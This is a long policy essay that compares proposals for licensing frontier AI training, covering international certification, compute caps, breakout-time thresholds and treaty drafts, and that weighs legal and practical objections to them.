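Norvania applies for certification to protect its car exports. The main countries that buy its cars have joined the IAIO and admit only products whose AI comes from certified countries. This rule could cover AI that engineers used to design a car as well as the software inside it. Norvania's parliament therefore passes a law creating the three licenses. If the IAIO requires this for certification, Norvania must also ban imports that contain AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting advanced chips to them.

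Few people in Norvania can test an advanced model, so the government asks the IAIO to monitor its companies as a service. IAIO staff do the technical checks, and Norvania's own authorities impose any penalties. This costs less than building a full agency, and foreign buyers may trust the results more. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared international inspections to an elevator company's inspections, which would be less credible if the building's owner did them.

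IAIO assessors then check whether Norvania's law meets the standard and whether its government can enforce it, and Norvania passes both tests. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, similarly judges countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws.

One of the startups plans a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Norvania's 3,000 chips deliver 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 40 percent utilization, so the run takes about 48 days. The startup submits its plans and a risk assessment, and the country's regulator grants the license without a vote by any foreign government. The run would be illegal under MIRI's agreement.

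Two years later, a foreign company offers to build a data center with 50,000 chips if Norvania will not closely inspect what it trains there. The government agrees. The IAIO's chip register, an optional part of the plan, shows that 50,000 chips have arrived without matching license applications. The IAIO first offers help, as ICAO did after a 2016 audit in Kyrgyzstan, when experts from several countries went to train local officials. When Norvania refuses, the IAIO withdraws its certification.

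Nobody has to organize sanctions against a country that loses its certification. Sanctions usually do some harm to the countries that impose them, so each country prefers to leave them to others. Under certification, every member's law already contains the import and export bans, and a government that wanted to spare Norvania would have to change its own law and risk its own certification. Norvania's carmakers lose their foreign markets, which gives them a strong reason to lobby their government to restore the licensing system.

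Losing certification makes a dangerous training run expensive for the country that permits it but does not stop the run, because the chips already in the country still work. At 40 percent utilization, Norvania's new data center delivers 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s and would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days, probably before the loss of trade had changed the government's mind.

Customs officers would also struggle to apply the import ban. A model trained in Norvania looks much like one trained in France, so sellers would need reliable records of where each model in a product came from. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They think world trade law would permit the bans under its exceptions for safety and national security, provided that member countries do not use those exceptions as a pretext for protecting their own industries.

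The threat is also weaker against large economies. Norvania needs its customers more than they need Norvania, which would not be true of the United States or China. Trager and colleagues concede that if a key country left, others might stop making enforcement a condition of certification, or the arrangement might collapse.

### Gladstone AI's plan and breakout time

The US State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a four-person firm, to study AI risks in November 2022, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The firm consulted more than 200 people in government, cloud companies, AI laboratories and other organizations. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) presents the plan that Gladstone produced for the department's review. The plan represents the views of its authors, not those of the US government.

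The plan starts with domestic measures. For the first one to three years, the executive branch would impose interim safeguards and control exports from the AI supply chain. Congress would then create a licensing agency called the Frontier AI Systems Administration. The Center for AI Policy adopted this name, almost unchanged, for the agency in its bill.

The United States would next try to have its safeguards written into international law. An International AI Agency would verify that countries followed them, and an AI Supply Chain Control Regime would let the United States and its allies limit the spread of advanced AI technology.

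Harris and colleagues discuss compute thresholds in terms of the "AI breakout timeline," which is how long someone would need to train, from scratch, a model that equals the best existing one. Nuclear experts use "breakout" similarly, for the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. A government that knows how long it needs to detect and stop a secret project can work backward to the amount of computing power it can leave unsupervised.

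The plan's example is a breakout time of 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. A rough calculation shows what this would require. Eighteen months is about 4.73 × 10^7 seconds, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP:

(2 × 10^25) / (4.73 × 10^7) ≈ 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s

At 40 percent utilization, about 1,060 of the chips in the earlier examples deliver that speed. Regulators would therefore have to ensure that nobody could use more than that many without their knowledge. If they needed only six months' warning, this limit could be three times as high. If better algorithms had cut the compute needed to match GPT-4 by two-thirds, regulators would have to lower the 18-month limit to about 350 chips.

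This method gives regulators a reason to choose one threshold over another, but they have to repeat the calculation whenever chips or algorithms improve. It also assumes that the model to worry about already exists. A frontier developer may build a model more dangerous than GPT-4, and the time a rival needs to catch up does not show whether the developer should have trained that model.

*On the Gladstone Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2024) describes the sample licensing tiers in the full plan. The second tier starts at 10^23 FLOP and the third at 10^24. A smaller model also enters the third tier if it scores 70 percent on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. Nobody could train a model above 10^25 FLOP. A developer below the third tier could enter it voluntarily to gain protection from strict liability.

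The sample ban would have covered GPT-4, which the public was already using. But a TIME article that OODA Loop quotes places the threshold just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. At that level, companies could have kept building models like the existing ones but not larger ones.

One of the plan's authors commented under Mowshowitz's review that all the figures were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". The commenter said they were meant to show how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, and that the field was changing too fast for any fixed number to last. Mowshowitz replied that people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway. He liked the tiered system but thought 10^27 FLOP was the lowest realistic level for a ban.

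Mowshowitz also asked why China would agree to the plan. The plan's supply-chain regime would limit the spread of advanced technology beyond the United States and its partners, while every country would be asked to accept restrictions under its treaty. Certification on Trager and colleagues' model offers China a better deal, because any country that met the standard would keep its access to members' markets and could qualify for their chips.

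### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield's paper, written in September 2024 and published in July 2025, describes four institutions that could develop over years or decades, starting with domestic regulation. Companies would at first have to give notice of training runs and later get approval for them. Over the same period, governments would also tighten security rules, audit data centers and decide whether companies could release their models. Chips would be the main source of pressure, because a company that refused oversight could not acquire enough advanced chips for a frontier run.

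An International AI Agency would harmonize these national systems and monitor them. It would start with simple checks, such as comparing a company's promised security with its actual security. Later it might monitor chips remotely and inspect data centers. The agency would therefore examine companies and their facilities as well as regulators, although Belfield sees this as a difference of degree from the IAIO. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only a random selection of chips for signs of tampering.

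The agency would also have a duty to promote AI and share its benefits, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. Its purpose would be to make frontier training safe enough to continue, so a permanent cap would fit badly with its mandate.

Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had found their regulation adequate. Belfield models the agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards. Restrictions on chip imports are easier to enforce than a ban on products that contain uncertified AI, because officials can count chips.

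The agreement could also start with few members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the critical steps in chip production. These countries would have an interest in denying chips to a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with weak rules as a tax haven attracts money. Norvania could keep using its 50,000 chips after losing certification, but it would fall further behind with each new generation of chips.

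Belfield concedes several drawbacks. Countries without access to chips would have more reason to smuggle them, make their own or find algorithms that need fewer. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a few countries deciding who may have advanced technology. China might see the agreement as hostile. Belfield also thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Without China, certification would not cover the main rival of the countries running it. Belfield replies that China already faces export controls and that the agreement would at least offer it a way to have them relaxed.

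The plan depends on the American government being willing to withhold chips. Belfield expected bipartisan support to keep the controls in place, but policy has since moved toward selling more. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, President Trump rescinded a Biden framework that had angered allies, which covered worldwide access to advanced chips, and began to promote exports of American AI. In January 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, named exporting American technology as one of three priorities, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. Washington still restricts some AI exports, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026. But a government that wants other countries to buy American technology has less reason to refuse chips to those with weak licensing.

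The last of the four institutions would train frontier models. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a frontier run could require 10^29 FLOP and a data center with tens of millions of H100-class chips, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The United States, its allies and leading companies could share the expense in a joint project organized somewhat like the F-35 fighter jet program. Belfield considers this safer and more legitimate than purely private or national projects, but less feasible. The remaining frontier projects would eventually join it, so national regulators would have few frontier runs left to license.

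### A treaty with a conditional halt

The 2025 review *International Agreements on AI Safety* ends with a proposal for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit to regular evaluations by governments' AI safety institutes. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member countries would have to ensure that its development paused.

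The proposal gives no figure for the threshold. The institutes would set and revise it and decide how to count compute, and they could add other measures. Suppose they chose 10^25 FLOP and a developer planned a run of 10^26. The developer could continue past the threshold, but evaluators with access to the model's inner workings would test it at intervals the institutes had approved. If they found at 4 × 10^25 FLOP that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the run would have to stop. If they were satisfied throughout, the developer could finish and later train a larger model.

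The institutes might also ask for a safety case showing that the risk is below a stated number. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management.

The United States and China would both have to join the treaty, which would ideally cover military models. It would not exempt an international laboratory, whereas the plans for MAGIC and for the joint laboratory in Cass-Beggs's framework convention would.

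The proposal does not explain what happens if the institutes disagree. Security restrictions may allow each institute to examine in depth only the models developed in its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. If the American institute cleared a model that Chinese officials considered dangerous, both governments could claim to be following the treaty. The proposal is also unclear about inconclusive tests. The institutes are supposed to be convinced that the risk is acceptable, which suggests that doubt should stop a run, but the duty to pause begins only when they find that the risk is unacceptable.

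Such doubt would be common. Britain's institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The review also cites Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may not be dangerous. For instance, a model may answer difficult biology questions without being able to guide an amateur through making a weapon. Righetti recommends tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts.

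Weak tests are a problem for every certification plan. An international body can establish that a regulator is honest, has skilled staff and refuses poor applications, but that regulator will still approve some dangerous models if the available tests miss a dangerous ability. Certification can stop governments from competing to have the weakest rules, but it does not answer the argument that nobody can yet judge whether the most powerful models are safe.

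### When certification becomes a cap

Trager and colleagues' plan uses 10^24 FLOP as a sample threshold for requiring a model license, the same level at which Miotti and Wasil's treaty bans training. The IAIO could also ban training above a certain level by adding a ceiling to its standard, without changing how it certifies countries.

In a footnote on domestic licensing, Trager and colleagues note that a "strict cap" on training compute could help manage the risks of models of unprecedented size and, with careful design, would affect only the leading companies. Their sample standard does not include one. Gladstone's sample tiers do include a ceiling, and writing those tiers into international law would make that ceiling a cap for every country that accepted them.

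A standard could also work almost like a cap, without setting a compute limit, if it required a proof of safety that nobody can currently provide, as the top tier of the Center for AI Policy's bill does.

Certification amounts to a cap when the agreed standard forbids countries to license training above a set level. Suppose the IAIO requires a license for runs of 10^24 FLOP or more and forbids licenses above 10^26. A developer in Norvania applies for two runs with identical safeguards, one of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and one of 2 × 10^26. The regulator may approve the smaller run if the evidence is good enough. It must refuse the larger one, or Norvania loses its certification even if the model turns out to be harmless. The cap would bind only certified countries, so a government outside the system could still allow the larger run if it accepted the loss of trade.

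## The case against licensing, at home or by treaty

Supporters of a cap and of certification disagree about how much governments should forbid, but agree that a developer should need official permission to build a powerful model. Critics object to this requirement, some because they think it violates free speech or invites favoritism, and others because they would rather regulate something other than models. Careful drafting could fix a badly chosen threshold and remove much of the officials' discretion, but it could not accommodate open weights, shield an American regulator from the president, or make a treaty as easy to repeal as a law.

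### Free speech and prior restraint

When the Center for AI Policy published its model bill in April 2024, Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" (quoted by thezvi). A prior restraint is a government action that forbids a communication before it happens. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the Constitution's First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War. It had to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and it failed. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how courts might apply this law to AI. Mark and Scher favor restricting dangerous models, and Scher also helped write MIRI's agreement.

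The critics' best precedent is a lawsuit over an export license requirement. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both the program and the academic paper about it, as Lawfare recounts, and Bernstein sued. A federal district court held that source code, the text that programmers write and read, is speech and that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. If model weights are also code, the Center for AI Policy's bill would require a permit to speak, because it would require permits to possess and to publish them.

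Other critics object on free speech grounds. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to count as pure speech. If so, a law regulating them would have to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling government interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that society is better off treating AI output as speech than letting officials decide which outputs to allow.

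Courts have not gone nearly that far. In Bernstein's case an appeals court did not extend its protection to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads, and the dispute ended before it reached the Supreme Court. Later appeals courts accepted that code can be expressive but let the government regulate what it does. Mark and Scher think weights resemble object code, since nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. The training algorithms that engineers write and debate probably do count as speech. The legal scholar Peter Salib points out that humans don't write a generative model's code and can't predict its outputs in any detail, so it is hard to treat those outputs as the developer's own words. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free-speech objection to California's S.B. 1047 "quite weak", a view its writers share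 even though they disagree about the bill's merits.

In July 2026 Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found no definitive guidance from the courts on AI output. xAI is already using the free speech argument against two state laws that are much lighter than a license. It sued Colorado over a law on algorithmic discrimination, claiming that developing a model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. It also challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose a high-level summary of their training data, as Simpson (2026) explains in *xAI v. Bonta*. A judge left that law in force but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", LawAI reports. A license to train models could therefore fail too.

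Mark and Scher nevertheless expect courts to accept licensing if it comes with four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The Center for AI Policy's bill does well on two, because officials have 60 days to decide and applicants can eventually go to court. It does badly on the other two, because officials would write the scoring standards later and the applicant has to show that its model is safe. Better drafting could supply the standards, but most supporters of licensing want the developer to carry the burden of proof. They hope courts will see the rules as content-neutral, meaning that the rules concern a model's dangerous functions and not its message. Courts do not require the four safeguards for content-neutral rules.

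A cap is legally riskier than a license. Mark and Scher warn that an outright ban on development would come close to a kind of restraint that courts almost never allow. MIRI's ban on research into better training methods would probably face the hardest test. The main precedent in its favor is a 1979 case in which a judge stopped a magazine from printing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government could point to what such bombs do, but Mark and Scher know of no comparable demonstration for AI. Signing a treaty would not help, because American courts place the Constitution above treaties.

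A broad free-speech ruling against licensing could backfire on its critics by pushing the government away from deployment permits and toward limits on chips, which the treaty plans also depend on. In *The Once And Future Fable #5* (2026), Mowshowitz predicts that if judges protected every use of a finished model, the government would stop developers from training it in the first place. Mark and Scher treat hardware as outside the First Amendment altogether.

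### Discretion and favoritism

The Center for AI Policy's bill would let officials score applicants on their reputation and their "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities". A new company would have little to show next to OpenAI or Google, which could point to years of earlier models. Mowshowitz, who supported most of the bill's aims, worried that officials could lock out newcomers or refuse a company that had annoyed them, and named Elon Musk as a possible target.

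Under the scoring system, a developer could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, collect as many points as possible and still fail to get a deployment permit, without having known what score it needed. A large company can survive such a loss more easily than a startup.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation of new technology, objected most to the agency's power to make rules. Congress normally has 60 days to review a major new rule before it takes effect, but the agency could skip the wait to contain a major security risk. If Congress rejected a rule, the agency could issue it again after changing one important threshold or consequence by 20 percent. For example, if Congress struck down a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the agency could replace it with 1.2 × 10^24. Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to let the agency skip the wait, but wanted to remove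 its power to reissue rejected rules.

The best defense of discretion is Mowshowitz's argument that fixed rules would have to be much stricter for everybody. If an agency must grant a permit to everyone who meets the written criteria, the criteria have to be safe even when a developer hunts for loopholes and ignores their purpose. An agency that can use its judgment can be more lenient with careful companies. Mowshowitz still wanted more of the scoring factors turned into definite requirements. A well-drafted law could do that for cybersecurity or customer checks, but not for the central question of whether a model is safe, as long as nobody has a reliable test for it.

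Political independence is the usual protection against favoritism, and the Supreme Court has largely removed it. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6 to 3 in the summer of 2026, the Court let the president dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies other than the Federal Reserve at any time. thezvi quotes the lawyer Ben Rossen, who imagines a commission that licenses large training runs and restricts deployment. Congress could not protect the leaders of such a commission from removal, nor those of the independent, bipartisan agency that ControlAI wants for the United States.

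Critics can also cite a federal judge's late-August ruling for Anthropic against the Defense Department, described by Calvert (2026) in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*. Calvert criticizes officials for making flimsy claims of a security threat. An agency that controlled training permits could use similar claims to stop a disfavored company's work.

International certification would not prevent political abuse of licensing. The body that Trager and colleagues propose would check whether a national regulator is too lenient. A regulator that refused permits to a president's opponents could still pass, because certified countries are allowed to be stricter than the standard.

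### Why open weights do not fit

A deployment permit under the Center for AI Policy's bill covers one version of a model and a specific set of users. A developer that posts the weights online cannot identify the users or fix the version, because anyone can download the weights and fine-tune them.

The scoring rubrics are also a problem for open models. Mowshowitz saw no way for officials to approve open weights in the high-concern tier, even after weighing the benefits of open development as the bill requires. A developer might at most share its source code or training data. By Mowshowitz's count, an open model fails five of the eight considerations. Once thousands of people have copies on their own machines, the developer cannot trace misuse, prevent risky modifications or shut the model down. It also cannot promise that the model will keep behaving as intended, since a user can train the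 safeguards away.

Critics see this as a strong reason to reject the bill. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that open models increase competition and offer particular advantages to nonprofits. If only closed models can get permits, everyone else has to buy access from a few companies on those companies' terms. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably still outweighed their added risks, though the next generation might be different.

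Defenders of licensing accept the result because they think it follows from the danger, not from how the proposals were drafted. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator has to be able to withdraw it, and nobody can withdraw a file that thousands of people have copied. Mowshowitz thinks the rubrics are bad only if there is no important risk, and he challenged advocates of open models to suggest another way to reduce the risk. Checks built into chips are one possibility, and could block malicious uses regardless of who supplied the weights. Ball rejects this idea because it would build a security weakness into every advanced chip and might let the government monitor all AI computing.

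Much of the dispute is therefore about the threshold above which a model should need a permit. A high threshold would exempt most open models, but a model above it could not be both open and subject to this kind of permit, however the law was written. A national rule also binds mainly the country's own developers. Americans could still download weights published by a foreign company, which gives supporters of licensing another reason to want a treaty.

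### Regulating companies instead of models

Some critics, including Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large developers, whatever models they train. They point to o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Such models improve when they use more computing power on each answer, which a training threshold does not count.

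Some risks do not come from any single model. A company may fail to stop a foreign government from stealing an algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might own one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but lacks dangerous biological data, and a weaker model that has such data. Using the two together could be much more dangerous than using either alone, and a regulator that examined them separately could miss this.

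In Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, the rules apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company might have to report regularly on dangerous capabilities it had found, and to disclose major decisions between reports, such as using a new form of training likely to make its models substantially more capable. Officials would not need to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with financial regulation. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug company's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

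A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that the split would be obvious. Smaller developers are a harder problem, because a startup could reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in Biden's order while spending far less than $1 billion. At the chip price used earlier, a run that size costs about $125 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread widely.

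They object to the trigger, and a licensing law could adopt theirs instead. They take no position on how strict the duties should be, and the possibilities they list range from simple disclosure to the site licenses and constant inspections that nuclear plants face. The company license in Trager and colleagues' plan already overlaps with some of this approach. Basing a worldwide cap on research spending would be harder. Inspectors can count the chips in a foreign data center, but they would struggle to audit a state-backed company's research spending, and they could not use a spending limit to determine which training runs to stop.

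### Private certifiers that developers choose

Ball's framework for private governance departs further from licensing, because developers join by choice. A government commission licenses several private bodies, and each writes its own safety and security standards. A developer picks one and submits to an annual audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models cannot sue the developer under tort law. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body finds that the developer has broken its standards.

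Competition among certifiers could reward the most lenient one. Under Ball's remedy, if a model from one developer causes a major accident, the commission can revoke the license of that developer's certifier, and every developer using that certifier then loses its protection. This gives developers a reason to avoid certifiers known to be careless.

Ball thinks competing bodies would find better methods than a single agency and could work across borders more easily than governments. According to thezvi, in the summer of 2026 Ball called for private auditors under government supervision and saw something very close to this in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft before Congress.

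The framework is weakest against the risks that most worry supporters of licensing. A reckless developer can decline to join and go on training. The incentive to join also applies only to misuse by customers. If a model escaped from its developer and harmed people, the victims could still sue, but a lawsuit afterward is little help against the kind of catastrophe MIRI fears.

### Mistakes that are harder to undo

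Mistakes in a treaty are harder to correct than mistakes in domestic policy, because no country can rewrite a treaty alone. Domestic proposals and rules can change fairly quickly. President Trump ended Biden's reporting requirements by signing an order, and the Center for AI Policy rewrote its bill in a year to exempt all but the biggest spenders.

A worldwide cap could also prevent countries from finding out that it was too low. A country that sets its own cap too low can learn from what happens elsewhere. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above Miotti and Wasil's proposed cap without a catastrophe. If every country had obeyed their treaty from the start, most of those models would not exist, and its members would not have had that record as a reason to raise the cap.

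Ball doubts that anyone could police global limits without surveillance of AI use around the world. Ball also describes how American export controls on chips grew, as buyers found ways around them, from restrictions on a narrow range of products for China to a plan to regulate large clusters of chips everywhere, all within about two years. The controls also appear to have made China more determined to build its own chip industry, and repealing them would not undo that. A treaty that denied chips to countries outside it could likewise create a rival supply chain that no future agreement could control.

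The drafts do allow for changing the limits or leaving. Under the 2023 treaty, members would review the thresholds at least once a year and could leave on six months' notice. Aguirre's agency could raise its limits if safety research succeeded, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty lets the safety institutes revise its threshold. Six months is less time than Congress takes to pass most laws, but a government that left the 2023 treaty might then face the export controls and sanctions that Miotti proposed for countries outside it. A country that left a certification system would lose much of its trade in AI products.

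Reviews can also lean toward stricter rules. Miotti expects the treaty's thresholds to fall, and the Center for AI Policy's domestic bill has a similar bias. The bill's agency would check every year whether the thresholds for high-concern models were adequate, but Mowshowitz thought it should also have to check whether they were necessary. If the agency tightened a rule, a court could generally overturn it only on clear and convincing evidence that the agency had exceeded its authority or that overturning the rule would pose no major security risk. Drafters could remove much of this bias by making each limit expire unless legislators or treaty members renewed it.

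A government that fears an international compute cap will be too low wants a short notice period for leaving the treaty, but the same clause would let a rival leave just as quickly and then train above the cap. Supporters of a cap would accept a harder exit because they fear losing control of a superintelligence more than they fear a limit that is too low. A critic who considers that danger remote has little reason to accept a worldwide rule that no country can repeal on its own.

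## What the treaty drafts took from the national proposals

The certification plans largely grew out of national licensing and were presented as extending it to other countries. The global compute cap mostly had other origins. Miotti and Wasil based their treaty on arms control agreements, and much of what it shares with the American bills probably comes from ideas that a small circle of researchers and campaigners was applying at both levels in 2023. Critics often attack national licensing and international controls together, as though the second had grown out of the first.

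### A national and an international agency in the same week

Licensing was already a familiar idea in Washington when Sam Altman testified on May 16, 2023. *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, written that week by the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, calls a license to build AI one of the leading proposals at the hearing. It adds that Senator Lindsey Graham had recently suggested something similar for technology companies at a separate hearing.

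Six days after the testimony, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international agency. Their *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argues that superintelligence will probably require something like the IAEA. Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They thought that tracking compute and energy use could help a great deal in making this workable.

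The agency Altman had described to the senators was American, and its main job was to grant and revoke licenses. The post mentions licenses only once, when it argues that companies and open-source projects below the threshold should not need them. The Decoder, a technology news site, nevertheless reported the post as a repeat of Altman's request to the Senate.

The post's order of steps also fits badly with the idea that national law was the model. Companies would first voluntarily adopt parts of what an international agency might one day require, and individual countries could implement them next. A national regulator would then be an early version of the international agency, working from a guess about that agency's future rules.

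OpenAI suggested, among other things, an agreed limit on how much frontier AI capability could grow each year, but it did not ask for a cap. The limit would slow developers without stopping them. OpenAI thought that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

Several people worked on both national and international proposals that summer. The post thanks Jade Leung, a lead author of the national paper by Anderljung and colleagues in July, and Miles Brundage, who co-wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI* the same month. Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager co-wrote both July papers, and Trager then led the certification plan published in August. Miotti's treaty cites *International Institutions for Advanced AI* and the certification plan. When an American proposal and an international one from 2023 look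 alike, it may simply be because the same people, or people who read each other's drafts, wrote both.

### Plans that extend a domestic regime

The clearest evidence of borrowing is in the certification plan. Trager and colleagues describe their approach as extending licensing to the global level and take their definition of frontier AI partly from Anderljung and colleagues. They also cite Altman's Senate hearing, the OpenAI post and Microsoft's licensing blueprint, but as signs of interest in international governance, not as sources for particular rules.

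Trager and colleagues published their plan in August 2023, before the Blumenthal-Hawley framework in September and Biden's executive order in October, and this timing limits what they could have borrowed. The United States had no licensing regime for frontier models that they could extend, so they built on proposals and on their own expectation that leading countries would adopt something similar.

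The treaty drafts took only part of their design from the national proposals. The rules that each country must enforce resemble domestic licensing, but the method of checking countries and restricting trade with those that fail comes from the international bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering. A licensing bill could not have supplied that method, because a national agency does not certify other governments.

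Gladstone AI's plan of February 2024 is just as explicit. After creating a domestic legal regime, Harris and colleagues write, the plan "[e]xtends that regime to the multilateral and international domains". This shows how the three authors intended the domestic and international halves of their plan to fit together. It is weaker evidence of how other treaty drafters used national proposals, because Harris and colleagues wrote both halves at the same time. Of the two agencies they propose, only the American one would license developers.

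Two weeks later the Center for AI Policy announced that its model bill "corresponds to" the domestic part of Gladstone's plan. Both texts are American, so the statement alone does not show that a national bill shaped a treaty. It may also mislead readers about which came first. Larsen (2023) wrote in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* on August 28, 2023, that the center had already proposed legislation with hardware monitoring, licensing, strict liability and emergency powers. The last three reappear in Gladstone's summary of its domestic part. Gladstone consulted AI safety organizations for its plan, but the summary does not name them. If the center was one of them, an American bill influenced a plan for international law through a consultant's report.

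### The arms control treaties behind the cap

Miotti says the principles of the 2023 cap treaty come from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the earlier draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. The wording confirms the first two. Miotti's withdrawal clause, which refers to "extraordinary events" and "supreme interests", follows the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires only three months' notice. The promise to negotiate an end to an AI arms race follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise about the nuclear arms race almost word for word. Miotti's definition of artificial intelligence opens with "the following, together or separately", as does the main definition in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

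The rest of that definition does come from American law. Its first five parts closely match a definition that Congress wrote into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The American definition begins with systems that perform tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances". This is probably the treaty's clearest case of copying from a national text, though the copied definition has nothing to do with licensing.

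The treaty's reference list includes neither a licensing bill nor the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. It does cite a July 2023 hearing of Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee, but as a source for Dario Amodei's and Yoshua Bengio's testimony on the dangers of AI.

Supporters of this reading can add that the treaty appeared in the fall of 2023, about six months before the Center for AI Policy published its model bill. Miotti and Wasil therefore could not have copied the published text, but they could still have drawn on the bill's ideas, because Larsen had already publicly described its main parts in August.

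Nuclear power regulation was a second source for both the national proposals and the treaty drafts, since Graham and Miotti both cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example. Miotti's policy paper draws on research into nuclear arms control verification and checks built into chips for its monitoring proposals. Its rule that developers must show their models are safe could have been written without an AI bill as a model.

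Later cap proposals have stayed close to arms control. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence. The precedents it cites include a convention restricting certain weapons, which had 128 parties as of 2024. The draft's definition of AI again includes tasks performed under "varying and unpredictable" conditions. Scher and colleagues cite Anderljung and colleagues, but as an example of an approach they reject. A citation of a national proposal therefore does not show that the drafters adopted its approach.

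### Matching provisions

The table below pairs similar provisions. "Documented borrowing" means that the international plan was explicitly presented as an extension of the national one. "Likely common source" means that both provisions probably came from the same people, organization or older model. "Mere resemblance" means that the provisions have similar functions but there is no good evidence of a connection.

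| Device | National version | International counterpart | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of training runs | thezvi on the Center for AI Policy's bill: developer files a plan before training | Scher and colleagues: country reports each run to an international body | Mere resemblance |
| Reporting of chips and data centers | Biden's order: owners report very large clusters | Miotti: governments report large concentrations of hardware | Mere resemblance |
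| Data center licenses | Microsoft's blueprint: licensed sites report large training runs | Trager and colleagues: certified countries license sites, which report frontier training | Likely common source |
| Licensing tiers | Center for AI Policy's bill: four levels of concern | Miotti: two thresholds that create three bands | Mere resemblance |
| Licensing tiers | Harris and colleagues: domestic safeguards, with sample tiers | The same plan: those safeguards in international law | Documented borrowing |
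| Permits | Licensing proposals of mid-2023 | Trager and colleagues: certified countries must license developers | Documented borrowing |
| Permits | Graham's comparison with reactor licenses | Miotti: proof of safety between the two thresholds | Likely common source |
| Emergency powers | Larsen: a "stop button" for AI | Miotti: a "kill switch" for AI | Likely common source |
| The regulator | Altman's American licensing agency | OpenAI: an IAEA for superintelligence | Likely common source |
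| The regulator | Harris and colleagues: a US licensing agency | The same plan: an International AI Agency | Documented borrowing |

Some of these judgments are debatable. For example, the data center licenses are so similar that direct borrowing is plausible. Microsoft published its version three months earlier, and two of its employees, Owen Larter and Simon Staffell, helped write the certification plan with Trager and colleagues. But the plan does not credit Microsoft with this rule, so it is safer to say that the two proposals had a shared contributor.

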